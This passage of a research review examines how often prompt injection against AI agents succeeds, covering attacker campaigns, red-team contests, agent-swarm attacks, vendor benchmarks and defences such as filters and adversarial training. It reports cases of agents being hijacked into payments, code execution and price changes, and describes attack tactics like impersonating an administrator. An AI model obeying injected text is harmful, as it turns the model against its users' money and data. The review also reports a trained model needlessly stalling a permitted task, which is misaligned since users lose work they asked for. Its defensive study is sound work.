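Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how many pages contained them, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The increase suggests growing interest, but four months of data from one archive are too little to show how fast attacks are growing.

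Security companies also monitor what criminals discuss on forums. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that one such company, Proofpoint, saw criminals advertise injection tools by subscription in closed forums. The adverts show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them. Another company, Bitsight, followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, together rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Because Bitsight combined the three topics, it is unclear how much of the growth concerned injection. All discussion of AI on the forums grew by 45% over the same period.

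People also often claim that prompt injection was found in 73% of AI deployments. None of the measurements above supports this, because they count web pages, injections and forum posts rather than sampling deployments. The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that testers managed to inject 73% of the systems they examined, which would be unsurprising, or that attackers had already done so, which would be far more serious. A reader would need to know which it means, and how the deployments were chosen, before using the number.

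### Demonstrated by researchers

Researchers have repeatedly made prompt injections work against widely used products. EchoLeak is one example, and many others involve coding agents. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes a series of reports that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published daily during August 2025. By the middle of the month he had covered ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Google Jules and several other tools, all vulnerable to some known form of prompt injection.

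Most of these tools write or run code, and they can be valuable targets because programmers' computers often hold passwords and access keys. Rehberger's reports show that the products had such flaws when he tested them, but not whether criminals had found the same flaws.

### Attempted by attackers

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The attacker had hidden 24 injections in the page, apparently to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. The attacker took far more trouble than most, using methods that ranged from invisible text to instructions that the page assembled only after it had loaded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad-review system.

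Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes an attempt to take money from agents that help programmers. The attackers set up a website that posed as documentation for a Python software package and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help might find it. In hidden text, they claimed that buying a $3 licence key would fix an error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, after which the site would produce a fake key. Zscaler connected the site to ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website.

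Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, then ran it on the site with 26 models. Four of them made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test took place in a sandbox with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit, though the company called its results "measurable real-world impact". The test shows that the page can cause some models to make a payment under permissive conditions.

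In Zscaler's second campaign, a fake site for the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

Attackers also publish malicious "skills", small components that give an agent new abilities. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. Some malicious skills override the user's instructions, which is prompt injection, while others download malware or steal data by ordinary means. The total includes both kinds and doesn't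 measure how many people installed them.

Help Net Security also reports a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread SmartLoader, a conventional malware program. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or tool connectors for agents. Their victims would be people who wanted to extend an agent, but the attack does not require a model to follow any malicious instructions.

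### Harm to victims

Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler describe no case outside a test in which an agent obeyed one of these instructions and its user lost money or data. The closest evidence of a financial loss is that the cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam Zscaler reported had received money. But the payments were larger than the sum the website requested, and Zscaler thought they might come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person rather than an agent, since the site showed human visitors the same false offer.

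Incident databases can record an attempt like this as a loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, although Zscaler's report documents none. A count of victims based on entries like this one could therefore be too high.

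Counts of the harm could just as plausibly be too low. Searches of web pages can find the instruction but not the agents that followed it. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspected that the attackers chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. A user might not notice a $3 charge, or might mistake it for a real licence fee that the agent paid as part of its task. To confirm that injection caused such a loss, an investigator would need the agent's record showing the hostile text followed by the payment, and the user would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

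## How well do current models resist prompt injection?

The leading models now resist almost every attack in the older public tests. An attacker who can try many times and learn from each failure still succeeds in some scenarios, even against the most resistant models. Many models with public weights are far less resistant.

### Why fixed tests stopped being useful

Researchers first used static tests to compare agents. In AgentDojo (2024), a popular example, an agent does a routine task with simple tools, and one of the tool results contains a fixed attack text. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, such attacks had stopped working on newly released frontier models (the most capable of their time) by the middle of 2025. When a test's attacks almost never succeed against any leading model, the test cannot show which model is safest,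 and researchers call it saturated.

A near-zero attack success rate is also weak evidence of safety. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences that had looked almost perfect against static attacks.

Old test scenarios can still be useful with a better attacker. The DeepMind researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's outer defences switched on. A publicly available attack program succeeded in two. The researchers' own program succeeded in six, with no more than 25 queries to the model. The difference of four scenarios is too small to show how much better the second program is, but the successes show that the model's resistance was incomplete.

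Newer tests have also become outdated quickly. TechFeed reports that Anthropic stopped using one Gray Swan benchmark because its Claude models had nearly saturated it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported the same problem with commonly used robustness tests and introduced an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses that those tests miss. Developers now depend on new attacks, which people or other models can supply.

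### A competition among human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) describes a three-week contest in which Gray Swan collected new attacks from 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user.

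Every model failed some of the time. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5% of attempts. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

The same results look worse when counted by scenario. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios in Gray Swan's final figures, which exclude four trial scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

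Several conditions affect how far these numbers apply elsewhere:

- Attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their text, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger sending an email would usually know neither.
- They controlled only one piece of outside content, and the agent had only one turn in which to respond.
- Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
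- Gray Swan asked developers to switch off the filters that some of them place around their models.

Gray Swan's rates don't establish an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. Its researchers call them an upper bound because real attackers would know less, but the rates also depend on the attackers' skill. Anyone could enter, regardless of experience, and a small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. If only those people had entered, the rates would probably have been higher.

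The developers were also involved in the contest. Anthropic proposed it and advised on the design, and its models performed best. Meta and OpenAI contributed too. But the contestants saw the models under random false names, so they could not easily have favored one company's model. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gray Swan compared attack success rates with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak link that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more.

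To see whether an attack made for one model works on others, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats a strong model is therefore likely to work on many weaker ones, but the reverse is rarely true.

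Some attacks also needed very little change from one task to the next. One participant wrote 63 almost identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### An attack by cooperating agents

The DeepMind study, published in November 2026, used models instead of human contestants and gave the attacker harmless goals. In one of its 100 scenarios, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected text is meant to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading instead. A model may refuse to upload a password file only because the request looks dangerous, but it has no such reason to refuse to record a blood-pressure reading. The researchers therefore argue that harmless goals better test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source. They add that an attacker could combine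 several harmless-looking steps to cause harm.

For each scenario, 16 attacking agents worked in eight pairs, starting with a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Each agent wrote an attack, tested it on the target model and revised it based on the result. The agents could also read a ranking of the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. Each agent could test up to 20 attacks, for a limit of 320 queries per scenario.

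The table shows the results when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study, ran the agents. A model resists a scenario if no attack succeeds within the given number of queries.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, 150 queries | Scenarios resisted, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
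| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are capable models with public weights, and by the end each had resisted one scenario in 100. Argon did far better but still failed in about a third of the scenarios.

A model's resistance also depended on which model attacked it. Argon resisted every scenario for 150 queries when any of three Gemini Flash models ran the attack, but only 87% of them when it faced a copy of itself. Across all seven targets, average resistance at 150 queries fell from 42.1% against the weakest Gemini attacker to 23.1% against Argon. The researchers found that Argon was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task, and at rewording text that had aroused suspicion. A model that resists today's attackers may therefore become easier to attack as better attacking models become available,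 even if it doesn't change.

These results may understate what the attackers can do. In the main test, the researchers kept the attackers' starting list of strategies fixed. In another run, the attackers began with an empty list and added each successful strategy to it for use in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash then withstood all 150 queries in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 34% in the main test. The study includes no result for Argon as the target under these conditions.

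The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other outer defences around the Gemini models, so the figures apply only to the models, not to Google's products. They tested no OpenAI or Anthropic model. Although the result was hardly flattering to Google, the company built both the test and the model that did best in it, so other researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone could rely on the ranking.

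### Why the two results cannot be compared

Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts in the competition and beat Argon in 34% of scenarios in the DeepMind study. These rates can't be compared directly, because the competition rate is per attempt, while a scenario in the DeepMind study counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of up to 320 attempts worked.

Counting both by scenario removes most of the difference. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario, and succeeded in 35% of the scenarios. The figure for Argon was 34% after a similar number of attempts.

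Even so, the match does not show that the two models are equally resistant. The human contestants chose which scenarios to attack, so some received far more attempts than others. They usually had to cause harm and conceal it, while the attacking agents only had to cause a harmless action. Opus 4.5 ran without extended reasoning, while Argon used a lot of it. Some of these differences made attacks easier and others made them harder, but nobody has measured by how much, so a fair comparison would require giving both models the same test.

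### What happens when an attacker tries again

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Real tries are not independent, and some published results show how far off the formula can be. Anthropic has reported success rates for different numbers of tries in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The measured rates in the next table come from accounts of those cards in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The expected rates are calculated by applying the formula to the rate for one try.

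| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, another Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

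The formula predicts too many successes in every row, and the error is large when there are many attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate of the attack on Opus 4.6 would have passed 78.6% by about the eighth attempt.

Differences between scenarios can explain much of this. Suppose a model always fails in one scenario out of 200 and never in the others. Its average rate is 0.5% per try, but 100 tries will still succeed in only 0.5% of scenarios, because the extra tries are wasted on scenarios where the attack can't work. More generally, if scenario $i$ has its own chance of success $p_i$ on each try, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ scenarios, then

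$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\le 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The two sides are equal for a single try, or when every scenario is equally difficult. Otherwise, using the average overstates what $k$ tries will achieve.

Attackers who learn from failure can break more scenarios than a constant success rate would predict. In the DeepMind study, Argon resisted 87% of scenarios for 150 queries. If the attacking agents had continued to break the remaining scenarios at the same rate, Argon would have resisted about 74% after 320 queries. It actually resisted 66%. This suggests that their later attempts were better, perhaps because they first worked through the prepared strategies and then began to pool what they had learned. The evidence is modest because the difference is only eight scenarios.

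Chance also affects whether an attack works, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Gray Swan's researchers found that many successful attacks failed when rerun on the same model. For models in the Claude and GPT families, at least half of the attacks worked the second time.

The success rate for a single try therefore poorly predicts what a persistent attacker will achieve. It would be better to measure success over the number of tries an attacker could realistically make. Even an attacker who sends only one email may have made many tries, because anyone who can buy access to the same model can practise privately and send only the attack that worked.

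### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, come from a benchmark it developed with Gray Swan and two government institutes, according to TechFeed. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Schneier reports rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company in that comparison, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are large, though Anthropic helped build the test and published the comparison.

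Resistance also depends greatly on where the agent works, so a good result in coding doesn't show that the same model can safely control a desktop. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without outer safeguards. When the model operated a system through its screen, as a person would, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

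Anthropic has tested its models as browser agents in 129 environments. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with extended reasoning on and safeguards off. The rate fell to 0.5% with safeguards on, and to zero with reasoning also switched off. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks across 129 scenarios and describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. "May have solved" is too generous, because the result shows only that this particular attacker failed, and Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in one set-up.

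Progress is hard to follow even within one company, as Anthropic's browser results show. When Anthropic introduced improved protections, it reported that its internal adaptive attacker, given 100 attempts in each environment, succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The later figure for Opus 4.8 is higher, at 31.5%, but a harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model, because the rate in the later table fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

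Evidence on whether extended reasoning helps is also mixed. Reasoning slightly increased the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, but when Gray Swan replayed its attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded against the version with reasoning and 35% against the version without it.

OpenAI reports robustness, where a higher number is better. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that on 7 October 2026 OpenAI gave the model a score of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. If the scores are shares of attacks, about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect score matters more for agents because it concerns text written by strangers. It can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0% unless both companies used the same attacks and allowed the same number of tries. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's earlier card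 for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

Fewer than 1% of the attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competition succeed against Google's recent Gemini models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, which cites the company's safety report on Gemini 4. The paper interprets this as a sign that attacks by people may be close to saturation. However, replayed attacks are static, even though people wrote them. The result shows that the new models resist attacks written for older ones, but not what the same contestants could do with a few weeks to attack Argon.

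### Tests from outside the developers

Late in 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, it measures the chance that at least one of 15 different injections succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest chance at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. Carbon was new at the time, released on 10 November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

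Models with public weights were generally more vulnerable. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The DeepMind study found the same pattern with different attacks and different versions of the models, so the gap is unlikely to come from one unusual test. The gap matters most to companies that run such a model on their own servers, because they must supply any outer defences themselves.

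Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself and controls the findings. It also works closely with developers and created 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose model still ranked last on injection. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers were turning to long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

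Government institutes have played a smaller part. The UK's AI Security Institute helped sponsor Gray Swan's competition and design its scenarios, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation commented on the scoring. Both received the full set of attacks. But Gray Swan ran and scored the competition, so the results are not a government assessment of any model.

Argon's failure rate was 2.3% against the tracker's 15 attacks and 34% in the DeepMind study, where 16 cooperating agents could revise their attacks up to 320 times. Someone choosing a model for an email assistant needs to decide which test involves attackers more like those the assistant will face.

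## How much protection do filters, special prompts and training give?

Developers can make a model less likely to obey an injection by rewording the prompt, screening incoming text with a classifier, or training the model further. Each approach stops many ready-made attacks. Special prompts, filters and early training methods do much worse when the attacker can revise the text after a failed attempt. Newer training methods have held up better, though mostly in tests run by the people who devised them.

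### How the three approaches work

Changing the prompt takes the least work because the model itself doesn't have to change. In spotlighting, the application marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model what the marks mean. In sandwiching, the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the genuine task comes last. Both methods only give the model a hint, which it may fail to follow.

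Special prompts help some models much more than others, even against static attacks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested several models against AgentDojo's static attacks. On Gemma-4-12B, 39.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 34.1% with sandwiching and 43.9% with spotlighting. On the more resistant Qwen3.8-27B, spotlighting cut the rate from 5.8% to 0.9%.

A filter is a separate classifier, often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each email, web page or tool result, and the application typically discards whatever the filter flags. PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI all work this way.

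Training changes the model itself. Teaching it the instruction hierarchy, so that it ranks instructions by their source, is one example. StruQ and SecAlign are two others, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe in terms of an agent's actions. For StruQ, developers record what the model does on a task with no attack, add an injection to the data, and train the model to do the same thing anyway. If $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, and $H'_t$ is the content of the context window at that step, injection included, training adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to reduce

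$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t).$$

This sum is small when the model gives the recorded actions a high probability despite the injection. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection, given the same contaminated input.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two mainly against jailbreaks. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Each of the paper's attacks repeatedly generated texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to write the next batch. These attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

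The table gives the results in AgentDojo for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the final column gives them for GPT-5 Mini, which is more resistant. The adaptive attacker was a search program that used a language model to rewrite its attacks, with up to 800 queries in each scenario. MELON, in the last row, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, an injection probably caused them.

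| Defence | User tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Adaptive success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
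| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for spotlighting and sandwiching as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from pairing spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time. The 95% doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where attacks succeeded 47% of the time with spotlighting and 75% without any defence, so spotlighting seems to have helped. The researchers expected a larger attack budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

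Training against fixed examples gave little protection. The developers of Meta SecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search program succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers trained a different attacker by reinforcement learning, and it succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried, usually by making its text look like a message from the system.

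Human attackers did even better than the search program. More than 500 contestants attacked some of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 challenges that the program also tried, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the contestants because hundreds of them could try a challenge that the program attempted only once.

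These attackers had more help than most real ones would. The search program received each filter's confidence score, and some attackers knew exactly how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break the defences, and deliberately left aside how difficult it would be. An attack success rate above 90% in their tests therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten hostile emails would succeed.

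### A weaker attacker still gets through

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less to work with. The attacker did not know which defence the agent used, and learned only how often each injection succeeded. It had six rounds to improve the text, and a single injection had to work on agents doing several different tasks. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences: two special prompts, four filters and four systems that restrict an agent's actions.

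With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but 28.0% of the revised ones succeeded. The success rate rose from 7.2% for static attacks to 15.4% for revised ones against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which tries to remove injections from the text. The filters still helped, since 52.4% of the revised attacks succeeded with no defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of them.

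Some of the low success rates for static attacks were not due to the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no protection, so almost any filter would have appeared to work.

Ma and colleagues also found that filters fail more often when users leave more decisions to the agent. If a user asks an agent to change an address and supplies the new one, an injected command doesn't fit the task. But if the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, an attacker can add the command as another item. The command may not look like an attack, so a filter has little to detect. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past the PIGuard filter in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside text.

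### The arithmetic of false alarms

A filter that flags more text will catch more attacks, but it will also flag more harmless documents. If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that it detects 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that a company screens a million documents, ten of them hostile. On average the filter catches 9.9 of the ten and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

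$$\frac{10\times 0.99}{10\times 0.99+999{,}990\times 0.01}\approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. If an employee spent a minute on each alarm, checking them all would take about 167 hours. To make even half the alarms genuine, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. It would need less accuracy for an inbox that attackers had singled out, where a larger share of the documents would be hostile.

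An application can avoid the checking by automatically discarding everything the filter flags, but then the agent loses material it needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard (see table). Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the completion rate by a quarter to a half on every model. Using the same benchmark, He and colleagues found no loss with PIGuard on one small model and a loss of five percentage points on another. The loss evidently depends on the model and set-up, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

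A filter can interfere more with users' tasks during an attack, because an injection often arrives alongside information the user wants. In a test by He and colleagues, one type of static attack was placed in data given to a Qwen3-4B agent. With PromptGuard, the attack succeeded 0.24% of the time, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks, about half the rate with no defence, because the filter had removed the useful text along with the injection.

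### A warning after the event

Detection also has to come before the agent acts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus began to follow the instruction, but a safety mechanism flagged the action as dangerous and stopped it.

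The researchers then tried to disguise the instruction. They eventually hid harmless code in an unusual form of JavaScript that uses very few different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the email to display it, and in doing so ran the code on a server. It warned the user that the email was suspicious, but only after the code had run.

Salt Labs reported the flaw, which the developer has since fixed, and TechRadar mentions no victims. Checking the code before running it could have prevented the problem even if the agent had not recognised the email as hostile.

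### Training against an attacker that learns

Early training methods used injections that people had written or produced from templates. A model could learn to resist those examples without learning to resist others. Developers now try to produce a wider range of injections by training a second model to attack the first.

The largest published example is GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In each round of training, it may change a single tool result or a few unimportant files that a defending model will read. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting one. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, and rewards the defender for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI trained it against many defenders at once because earlier attackers trained against only one often settled on a narrow set of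 attacks.

In a recreation of the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red found attacks that worked against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than people had. It also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. By posing as an administrator, it got the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the trained model succeeded, although the model lacked the outer defences that protect OpenAI's products. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's rate of resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of those failures may be scoring errors, but OpenAI calls robustness "far from solved".

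The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-Red produced both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. A model could learn to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce and still be vulnerable to others. OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the contest, and none worked on GPT-5.6, but their text was fixed and not adapted to the model's responses.

### When more attack examples did not help

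He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training data. On 560 practice tasks with the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They trained copies of the model on each collection, then tested them with three attacks not used in training. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with two training methods, supervised training, in which the model imitates recorded actions as in StruQ, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and receives rewards.

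The table gives the success rate of whichever of the three attacks worked best, with the number of tasks out of 40 in brackets. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
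| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But two of those differences amount to only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The tasks were also unusually difficult to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks on these tasks had already worked against an unprotected model.

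He and colleagues think that both attackers kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, so they designed PIPETTE to look for new ones. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and a program estimates how well the tricks found so far explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE receives an additional reward of $1-E$ for a successful attack, where $E$ is the estimate, so rewording an old trick adds little reward. Failed attacks receive no additional reward.

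PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the best defence in every comparison, so more examples are not harmful in themselves. The results fit the idea that variety matters more than number, but they do not prove it, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers gathered them. According to Help Net Security, the researchers have not checked the program's estimates of variety against human judgement.

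The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to look for instructions in each tool result and to check that every action serves the user's request. The agent receives one reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and another for making these two checks in its reasoning. A third reward, calculated for each token, favours tokens that the model would be more likely to produce if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. After this training, adaptive attackers with about 250 tries at each of 40 tasks succeeded in 0% to 10% of the tasks on three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. The hardened models completed about as many ordinary tasks as the originals.

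This result is much better than those for StruQ and Meta SecAlign, but the attackers were also weaker. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to write their attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack instructions also contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. A more capable attacker that knew about the agent's two checks might do better, but nobody outside the project has yet reported testing this.

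### The cost of learning to distrust tool results

Training can make an agent safer by making it less willing to act. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password. The service sends a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The original model found the code and finished the job. A model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task alone. It had learned not to act on what tools returned, even when the task required it.

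A method called RAISED, which Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to prevent this. The original model invents tasks, including many in which a tool result contains a necessary next step, and solves them. It then writes injections to insert into the tool results. The researchers train a copy of the model to make the same predictions, token by token, with the injection present as the original made without it. If $q_i$ is the original's distribution over possible next tokens at position $i$, and $p_i$ is the copy's, training reduces

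$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p_i),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The copy also trains on the same tasks without injections, so that its ordinary behaviour changes as little as possible.

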